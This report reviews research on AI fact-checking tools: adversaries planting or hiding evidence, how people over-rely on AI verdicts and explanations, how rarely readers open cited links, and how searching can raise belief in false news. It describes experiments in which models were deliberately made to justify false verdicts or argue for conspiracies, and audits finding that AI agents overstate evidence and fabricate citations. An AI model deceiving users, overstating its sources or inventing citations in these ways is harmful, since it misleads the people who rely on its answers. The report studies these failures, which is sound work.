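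A trial before buying the tool probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. A random sample of 100 claims would include two targeted ones on average, and about 12% of samples would include none. If the tool failed on both targeted claims, the newsroom would see two errors in addition to about five ordinary ones.

The tool's average accuracy is still useful to someone who asks about ordinary subjects, since an adversary can't prepare evidence for every claim. It is less useful to fact-checkers, because they prefer to check harmful, fast-spreading claims, which an adversary has most reason to target. If a newsroom used the tool only for disputed election claims and half of those were targeted, the tool's accuracy would be 67.5%. To detect this, the newsroom would have to test and report the tool's accuracy on targeted claims separately.

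### False security and the case for showing evidence

Abdelnabi and Fritz warn about a false sense of security. For example, someone who has only seen a rumour on social media knows that they haven't checked it. If they put it through a tool and read a passage that supports it, they may believe that they have. They then have less reason to keep looking, and they have a quotation to show anyone who doubts them. If the passage was planted, they are worse off than if they had never checked.

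Abdelnabi and Fritz extend this worry to cases where the tool reaches no verdict. A result of "not enough information" means that the tool found no refutation, which is normally mild evidence for the claim. Suppose a tool refutes 70% of false claims and never refutes a true one. A claim with a 50% prior chance of being true is then about 77% likely to be true if it escapes refutation. If saboteurs have hidden the evidence against 60% of the false claims the tool would have caught, that probability is only about 58%. The reader can't tell from the result whether evidence has been hidden.

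These calculations show what people ought to conclude, but the false sense of security is a prediction about how they will actually respond. Experiments have measured how tampering changes a system's verdicts, and Menick and colleagues measured the gap between support and truth, but neither tests that prediction. To test it, researchers would have to show some people a wrong verdict with a planted passage and others the same verdict alone, then compare how confident they were and whether they looked elsewhere. Participants in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) did consistently rely on what a tool displayed to check an AI system's claims.

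Researchers who recommend these tools have often been vague about whether the tools would help. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking. Only 18% of the clearly described uses for the technology, and none of the vaguely described ones, came with citations to support the idea that they would work.

Tools should still show their evidence, because fact-checkers can't answer any of the six questions from a verdict alone, and many of the errors that inspection exposes are common. Rao and colleagues checked the links that ten AI models and research agents gave as citations. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated citations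 in 2,810 biomedical papers.

Anyone can find a dead link by clicking on it, and software can check links automatically. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking their own links, the share of links that didn't work fell below 1% for each model. That is a large improvement for readers, but it doesn't help detect planted evidence, because a newly planted page will load and is less likely to have disappeared than an honest page from ten years ago.

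Reading the passage catches a different set of mistakes. GopherCite once gave an exact date in 1977 for the day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, but the lines it quoted from the poem contained no date. A reader can see that the quotation doesn't support the answer without knowing anything about rugby. Nakano and colleagues argue more generally that it is much easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and that people agree more often about whether the source supports it.

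Showing fact-checkers the evidence also makes an attacker's job harder, because a planted passage then has to convince a person as well as mislead the software. The planted sentence about Charles Manson's innocence might mislead a classifier, but few people who read it would believe it.

A displayed source may be most useful for giving a suspicious reader somewhere to start. If a tool shows the passage behind the Tisza claim, rather than reporting only that the claim is "supported", the reader has an organisation to contact, a figure to search for and a website whose owner they can look up. Any of these leads could expose the hoax, but only if the reader follows it up.

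## How people respond to automated verdicts and explanations

People follow up a displayed source only if they already doubt the verdict a little, or at least think checking it is worth a few minutes. Many experiments have measured how often people accept wrong answers from AI systems. Most used members of the public who were recruited online and paid a small sum, so the results don't transfer directly to professional fact-checkers.

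### Measuring reliance

Suppose a tool checks 100 true-or-false claims and gets 80 right. A person sees each verdict, then accepts 72 of the 80 right ones and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Two rates describe this behaviour:

- *Overreliance* is the share of wrong verdicts that the person accepts: 14 / 20 = 70%.
- *Underreliance* is the share of right verdicts that the person rejects: 8 / 80 = 10%.

Because each claim is either true or false, rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right answer. The person therefore gets 72 + 6 = 78 claims right, two fewer than the tool alone, because they corrected six of its errors but rejected eight of its correct verdicts.

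Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. The overreliance rate, which is the share of a tool's wrong verdicts that a person accepts, overstates this bias because the person might have got some of those claims wrong anyway. If someone accepts 14 of 20 wrong verdicts but would have misjudged 10 of those claims without the tool, the wrong verdicts added four errors, or 20 percentage points. Researchers can estimate this increase only if other participants judge the same claims without the tool.

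These rates measure only the final decision. A person can doubt or even check a verdict and still accept it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, lists scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes.

Low overreliance isn't always the right goal either. Someone who accepted every verdict in the example would have an overreliance of 100% but a score of 80, which is higher than 78. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, therefore prefer to ask whether a person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than the person would alone. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, trusting the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

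Attackers who plant evidence take advantage of sensible trust in the tool. In the newsroom example, the tool was right on only 40% of the targeted claims. If the person kept the same habits, accepting 90% of right verdicts and rejecting 30% of wrong ones, they would get 36 + 18 = 54 claims right out of 100. That is more than the tool's 40 but far below their usual 78, and they would have no obvious sign that anything had changed.

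### Explanations compared with passages

People check claims much faster with an AI explanation than with search results, but they also accept more of the AI's errors. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with 80 people, 16 in each of five groups. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation based on those passages, both, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim.

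ChatGPT's ordinary explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants did.

| What participants saw | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

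Across all the claims, participants got 74% right with the explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, participants accepted it 65% of the time, whereas people without help got only 51% of the same claims wrong. Automation bias therefore raised their error rate on these claims by about 14 percentage points.

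Adding the passages to the explanation didn't clearly improve accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. It was 43% with the passages and 35% without them, a difference that could easily be chance with groups this small. Participants who accepted wrong explanations often commented that the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT.

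The model was GPT-3.5 from the summer of 2023, so its error rate is out of date, but the findings about people are less dated. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. They deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. Each participant could consult the full article, three passages from it, or another AI's explanation of the answer.

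People accepted 86.5% of the answers when they had the explanation, although only 70% were right. They accepted 71.5% with the full article and 64.7% with the passages. Together with the accuracy figures, these averages imply that people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers with the explanation, 26% with the article and 19% with the passages. But the passages made people too suspicious, and they rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 2% in the explanation group. These opposite errors nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three groups.

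Participants did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the article or the passages, but they put more trust in the AI that had supplied the answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people accepted more answers, inferred that the AI must be accurate, and examined its later answers less critically.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed test of a stronger system. It tested an AI checker that searched the web and judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The checker was right on 87.7% of them, while people working alone averaged 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people working without it did better. Separate groups of people received different parts of the checker's output.

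Search results with selected quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved people's accuracy on those 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the checker's verdict was right, people with the quotations scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, so the quotations did no measurable harm. People who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

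The benefit faded as people gained experience. In a later round, participants from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy on the difficult ones. Showing them the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy. A trial with newcomers may therefore be a poor guide to what helps someone who checks claims every day.

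### Verdicts on news headlines

Unlike with trivia claims, people often have an opinion about a political headline before the tool gives its verdict. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, published in PNAS in 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a fact check by ChatGPT under every headline, some could click to see one, and others saw human fact checks or none. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

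ChatGPT, again running GPT-3.5, correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and said it was unsure about the other 13. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Seeing ChatGPT's checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Human fact checks raised it by 18 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines. The difference between the two effects partly reflects accuracy, since ChatGPT gave the right verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines.

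ChatGPT's fact-checks did some harm when they were wrong or unsure. Belief in the true headlines it called false fell by nearly 13 points. Belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, and willingness to share them rose by about as much. ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines, so their wording may explain these increases. Still, the result suggests that readers may take the uncertain verdicts that camouflaging produces as mild support for a claim.

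Si, DeVerna and their colleagues studied unintended errors. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately had GPT-3, an even older model, justify false verdicts. Their 1,192 participants rated headlines or trivia statements on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", read the AI's feedback, and could then change their rating. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a label, and others saw a label with an explanation. One deceptive explanation supported an invented story about Planned Parenthood by describing a bus tour with stops in several cities.

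A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by roughly another 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by roughly another 0.7. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect people. Those who said they knew the topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their knowledge.

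Newer models can also mislead people in conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a leading AI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Truth still had some advantage, because arguing against a theory produced more of the large changes of mind.

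### When AI help worked, and when people refused it

Several experiments have had more encouraging results. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, people at every level of education judged claims more accurately with an AI model than alone, and most accurately with both a model and web search. In one set of results, accuracy with both ranged from 81.0% to 87.7%, depending on education. *CANDY* also concluded that the models were not fit to check facts without human oversight, so a model can be too unreliable to work alone and still be a useful assistant.

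*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) also found that people's beliefs became more accurate after they read an AI's personalised responses. These participants were more likely than a control group to say they felt better informed. But Costello's participants gave their highest informativeness ratings to a model that was promoting a conspiracy theory, so feeling better informed is a poor test of whether an AI has helped.

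An experiment by Warren and colleagues provides the strongest evidence against the idea that explanations cause overreliance. Its 208 participants assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, with two documents to read and an AI verdict that was wrong half the time. They relied on 73.4% of the right verdicts but only 35.7% of the wrong ones, and adding an explanation did not significantly change either figure. Some participants said that comparing the explanation with the documents helped them notice errors in the AI's reasoning.

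Part of the gap between 35.7% and the 65% in Si's experiment comes from the answer choices. Si's participants had to call each claim true or false, whereas Warren's could choose to "do more research", a safe answer when they were unsure. That option also makes underreliance look higher than it is, because wanting more research before publishing a correct verdict is hardly a mistake. The researchers had also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, and had removed the names of the sources. Participants still tried to judge the sources from the writing, and some trusted documents more if they contained statistics, which a forger can easily add.

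People sometimes reject good advice. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could use any other source they liked. Some checked everything because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others saw no need to question it. Participants' existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, had more influence on whether they checked than anything about the answer. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more when the chatbot's style was warm than when it was neutral.

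AI help sometimes makes no clear difference to people's accuracy on questions the AI gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point rise on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant. People who saw the model's answers still adopted the wrong ones more often than not.

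### Why explanations often fail to help

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, a maze, finding a route to the exit takes a long time, but anyone can quickly trace a route that an AI has highlighted and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations in AI research don't let people verify the answer. For example, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list the factors it weighed most heavily, which describes how it reached the prediction but doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

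Fok and Weld compared 29 tests from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence score. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, which makes such a neat match less surprising.

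A quotation can also let readers verify an AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a biography that says so, a reader can confirm the answer by reading it. But Fok and Weld apply this only to answers "from trusted sources", and planted evidence does not meet that condition. If a forged biography gave a different town, the highlighted sentence would look just as conclusive.

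In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no difference in small ones, because people could solve those easily anyway. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and reduced overreliance no more than the answer alone.

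People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. This suggests people don't defer to a machine when they can plainly see it is wrong.

Every wrong route in these experiments crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Planting evidence is like erasing the wall. The route is just as easy to trace, but tracing it no longer reveals that it leads to the wrong exit. Displaying a planted passage more clearly would therefore make it quicker to read but no easier to reject. The reader would have to investigate the source, which takes more work.

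In the newsroom with 1,000 claims, the tool gave wrong verdicts on 12 of the 20 that adversaries had targeted. If investigating sources takes ten minutes per claim, doing so for every claim would take 167 hours, or about 14 hours for each of those errors, even if the checks caught them all. If adversaries had targeted half the claims, the same work would uncover an error every 33 minutes. A newsroom could reasonably skip most of these checks for ordinary claims and require them for disputed election claims.

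That requires fact-checkers to recognise which claims someone has a reason to target. Fok and Weld describe a similar skill in photographers, who usually leave their camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow because they know it fails there. But the photographers have learned this from experience and can see the snow, whereas a fact-checker who has never discovered a planted source has had no such practice.

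### From ordinary errors to planted evidence

The experiments differ in why the AI was wrong and in what participants had in front of them.

| Study | Why the AI was wrong | What participants had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Ordinary model errors | Genuine Wikipedia passages, an explanation, or both |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Ordinary model errors | The headline and ChatGPT's answer |
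| Jain and colleagues | Ordinary model errors | Real web pages and their own searches |
| Warren and colleagues | Model errors that the researchers selected | Two real documents without source names |
| Irons and colleagues | Wrong answers made for the experiment | The genuine article, passages from it, or an explanation |
| Yazan and colleagues | Wrong answers made for the experiment | The open web |
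| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Wrong answers made for the experiment | The maze |
| Danry and colleagues | A model justified false verdicts on purpose | A label, sometimes with an explanation |
| Costello and colleagues | A model argued for a conspiracy theory on purpose | A conversation with the model |

Only the studies by Danry and colleagues and by Costello and colleagues tested deliberate deception, and in both the AI itself deceived participants. None of the experiments involved tampering with the evidence that an honest tool retrieved.

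Studies of ordinary AI errors probably overstate how well people resist planted evidence, because participants often caught the errors through flaws that a careful forger would avoid. In Si's experiment, people who overruled a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. ChatGPT called it false that the American politician Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and then been taken to New York for burial, but its explanation said he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when the verdict didn't follow from them. If someone plants a sentence falsely describing Telemundo as an English-language network, an AI can write an explanation that is consistent, logical and faithful to that source.

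There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Some planted evidence is clumsy, like the sentence about Charles Manson's innocence. Many of the claims in Si's study concerned trivia, such as how often the Bee Gees had toured, so most people had no opinion on them and little reason to resist ChatGPT's answer. A forger is more likely to target a disputed claim. Some readers would doubt the verdict simply because the claim is disputed, while others would accept it more readily because they already agreed with it.

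Si and colleagues provide an indirect comparison for camouflaged evidence. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80.4% when the ten passages included all the sentences needed to settle a claim, and 67.6% when some were missing. Every group of people that had help was also less accurate when sentences were missing. Nobody had hidden those sentences, and claims with hard-to-find evidence may be harder to judge anyway. Still, participants faced much the same problem as they would after sabotage.

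Planting would probably do the most to undermine the advice to show people passages without a verdict. Jain and colleagues note that their quotations may have been accurate even when the checker's verdict was wrong, which would explain why people could read them without harm. A planted passage reverses this, because the quotation is false while the AI's reasoning from it may be sound. People would then lose the protection they had in that experiment, unless they found better evidence by searching themselves.

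## Whether people check cited sources, and what happens when they do

Readers who never open a planted page can't notice anything wrong with it. The best evidence of how often people open the links in AI answers comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 American adults let researchers record the sites they visited. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary, usually with at least three links. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of their visits to pages that included a summary.

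They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because Google showed them more often for questions and long searches, where a short answer may be all that people want. Pew may also have missed some clicks on links in the summaries, since it repeated the searches weeks later and recorded only the first three links in each summary. Even so, the true rate would have to be many times higher for most summaries to have had a link opened. But most of these people were presumably not trying to check a disputed claim.

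People report clicking much more often in surveys. In its 2026 annual survey of news habits, the Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets whether they click through to the news sources that chatbots cite. The journalism site iMEdD Lab reports that 4% always or often do, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives 42% from the same survey. Both figures can be right, because the 4% is a share of all respondents and the 42% is a share of chatbot users. According to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026), a podcast about the survey, 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the past week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%.

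PPC Land's *News sites are dying social media and chatbots are eating the audience* gives the 4% as a share of chatbot users, which makes them look a tenth as likely to click as they say they are. It also reports that those who do click mainly want to verify something or learn about the publication. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, cites a British survey for a publishers' association in which a lower share, one in four ChatGPT users, said they click through to links. People may overstate a habit that sounds responsible, so these answers are weaker evidence than browsing records.

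### How often people check in experiments

Researchers have also observed how people judge AI answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants but did not mention the references. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded whether people hovered over a citation to see its web address. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people AI answers, half of which came with three links.

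| Study | Who took part | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 900 US adults going about their normal browsing | Clicking a link in Google's AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 people whose answers had citations | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students judging accuracy | Clicking a reference in ChatGPT | About 12% |
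| Kim and colleagues | 308 people answering hard factual questions | Opening at least one of three links | 25.8% of answers |

ChatGPT got the most attention of the nine assistants in the student study, so 12% is the highest figure. The students were still satisfied with most of the answers. In Kim's experiment, people varied widely around the average, with 189 of the 308 never opening a link and 45 opening at least one every time they could.

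People check sources more when someone is watching. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, and these participants opened sources 63.8% of the time. A newsroom that tests a tool by watching its staff use it may therefore see much more checking than it will get in everyday work.

### Trust in citations that nobody has opened

Ding and colleagues let 303 people ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation appeared only as a number until the participant moved the mouse over it. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase of about 0.4 points with citations was small but statistically significant. The difference between one citation and five was not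 statistically significant.

For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant citations with random ones from other people's questions. They state in the abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the results don't clearly support this. In the statistical model, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and having random ones lowered it by 0.27, for a net increase of about 0.13. The researchers report no test of whether that increase differs from zero. When participants had looked at the random citations, their average trust was 7.55, which was not significantly different from trust in answers without citations.

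The 0.27-point penalty is odd because people could tell that a citation was random only by moving the mouse over it, which they did for fewer than one answer in ten. To lower the overall average by 0.27, those answers would have had to score nearly three points lower than the rest, and they didn't. The people who got random citations may have been less trusting to begin with. The researchers also analysed ten ratings from one person as if they had come from ten people, which makes every difference, including the 0.4, look more certain than it is.

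There is better evidence that a bad citation can raise trust. In a preregistered experiment on a large, representative sample of Americans, links and citations significantly increased trust in AI search, even when the links were wrong or invented (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of over 24,000 paired interactions with AI search systems, the number of citations influenced which answer people preferred, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims.

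Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted an answer, which matters more to a fact-checker than a trust rating. Their participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Theta gave its answers alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Confidence after a wrong answer (1–7) |
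|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Links alone lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by about six. Few other features in these experiments improved both rates. But most AI assistants give an explanation as well, and adding links to an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only about six points. People were also more confident in their final answers when they had links, including when Theta was wrong.

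People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when the explanation was consistent (83.3%). In one explanation, the claim that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the particular questions may account for some of the difference.

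Opening a link helped, but when Theta was wrong, people who opened one were still usually wrong too, even though the sources were mostly accurate. Those who opened at least one link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links and ignored them. Some who opened a link may have skimmed the page. Others may have opened one that didn't settle the question, because the researchers had chosen the three links at random from a longer list.

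In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when the linked pages contradicted it. One wrote, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer." This approach works only if the pages are reliable. Kim and colleagues didn't test false sources, but they warn that junk links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

### What a click can catch

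AI citations often fail when nobody has tampered with anything. They can fail in three ways:

- *The source doesn't exist.* The assistant has invented a link or a publication.
- *The source exists but doesn't say what the assistant attributes to it.* The RT article that Claude cited for the Tisza figure is an example.
- *The source says it, but it is false.* The Pravda page that Claude cited for the same figure was presumably one of these.

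Someone who opens a cited link can compare the answer with the page, which is enough to catch a source that was invented or misreported. Even a careful reader won't catch a real source that contains false information this way, because the answer matches the page.

Audits have mostly counted failures that readers could find by clicking the links. Some links lead to no page, as Rao and colleagues found, but more often the page exists and does not fully support the claim. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2023 study of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang found that the answers frequently contained inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites a 2025 audit from Columbia University's Tow Center among the evidence that AI citations still routinely fail to support the claims beside them.

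That 2026 audit also compared how often six chatbots cited sources with how often they answered questions about the news correctly. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers, the second-highest rate, but ranked fifth for accuracy at 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7%, and ranked third for accuracy at 93.7%. The audit found no significant relationship between citation rate and accuracy. Six models are too few to rule one out, but the result doesn't support trusting an answer more because it has citations.

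Newer systems rarely make things up entirely, but they often overstate what they have read. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied seven AI systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. The study used AI models to gather the evidence for and against each main conclusion from the report's cited documents, and then to score how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. At least 22% of every system's conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence justified, on each of four sets of questions. The share was 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. Less than 2% of the commercial systems' conclusions got the worst score, which covers pure invention.

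These figures depend on what an AI judge counted as overstatement, so the differences between systems are probably more reliable than the exact shares. One report concluded that a newer way of generating images looked more promising than the established one. It cited a paper in which people preferred the newer model's pictures, but the newer model scored lower on a test in the same paper.

A reader who only glanced at the source would miss that kind of error, because the paper is real and one of its results supports the conclusion. They would have to keep reading to find the result that doesn't. Overstatement therefore falls somewhere between a misreported source and a false one. Singha Roy and colleagues think it happens partly because the systems don't read enough either. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and presumably had only search excerpts for the rest.

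Someone who opens every cited link still sees only a fraction of what the assistant found. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined real conversations and found that ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the roughly 1.2 million links its searches returned, while Grok cited 1.8% of the links from its searches. Leaving out most results is reasonable, since many will be irrelevant or repetitive. But if an assistant retrieves both a planted page and a correction and cites only the planted page, nothing in the answer will lead the reader to the correction.

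### When people search for themselves

A reader has to leave a false page and check other sources to expose it, which is called lateral reading. Media literacy courses often recommend this, usually with a search engine. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested the advice in five experiments with Americans, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In all five, searching made people more likely to believe false news.

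Participants rated popular articles as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common rating counted as correct. In the first and fifth experiments, one group searched online before rating an article and another was not told to search. In the other three, the same people rated an article, searched, and rated it again.

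| Experiment | When people searched | Change in share calling false articles true | Change in share calling true articles true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | Within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Before and after | Within 48 hours | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3. Before and after | Three to six months later | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. Before and after, COVID-19 only | Within 72 hours | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
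| 5. Separate groups, with browser tracking | Within 72 hours | +10.7 points | +15 points |

In the first experiment, searching raised belief in the false articles from roughly 30% to 36%. But it also raised belief in true news, as the right-hand column shows, and in both experiments with separate groups this increase was larger than the one for false articles. Searching seems to make people more willing to call any article true, perhaps because they usually find something that agrees with it. Belief in true news rose mainly for articles from low-quality sources, with no consistent effect for mainstream ones.

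Searching appears more harmful in the before-and-after experiments. In the second of these, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer the other way. Aslett and colleagues compared these people only with their own earlier answers, so some might have changed their minds on a second look without searching. The experiments with separate groups don't have this problem.

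Aslett and colleagues' explanation is that people searching for a false story encounter data voids. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's search results. Searches about false articles brought up at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. People whose results were at least 10% unreliable sites believed the false articles more than the group that had not searched, but people who saw only very reliable sites did not. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who got poor results also tended to have lower digital literacy and may have differed in other ways.

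The wording of a search strongly affected whether it returned unreliable sites. One false article claimed that COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates were causing an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" before it. Reliable publications had no reason to use the phrase, so it led people to sites repeating the story. More generally, 77% of searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

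Someone planting evidence could exploit this by inventing a distinctive phrase and using it both in the claim and on the pages meant to confirm it. A fact-checker who searched for the phrase would then find those pages first.

In *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalysed the searches from the fifth experiment and concluded that how people search matters more than whether they do. When people recognised that an article was false, they had made more searches on average (1.82, compared with 1.53 when they believed it), and those searches shared fewer words with the headline and returned more reputable sites. It is unclear here too which caused which, because someone who already believes an article may search once, using its wording, and stop.

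Elsweiler and colleagues then tried to teach people to search better. They gave 200 people a misleading article that was only a few days old and, in four of the five groups, a tip such as using their own words or making several searches. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the search results. Overall, 59% recognised that the article was misleading and 31% believed it. Recognition was highest in the group told to read all the search results before writing a new search, at 77.8%, compared with 60.0% in the group that got no tip. But each group had only about 40 people, and the researchers had not planned to test that difference. Because everyone could search, the study can't confirm or refute Aslett's main finding.

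No one seems to have published a direct replication, but one study suggests the opposite effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers were already doubtful, which may have led them to look for corrections, whereas many of Aslett's participants had no strong reason to distrust what they had read. The topic alone can't explain the difference, since Aslett's fourth experiment was also about COVID-19.

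An AI assistant writes the search itself, which could help if it avoids the claim's own vocabulary. Elsweiler and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 write searches for 17 false articles from Aslett's fifth experiment. Its searches shared few words with the headlines and mostly returned highly rated sites. But the articles were more than two years old by then, and many of the unreliable pages had probably disappeared or dropped in the rankings, so the result may not hold for new claims.

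## How professional fact-checkers judge evidence from machines

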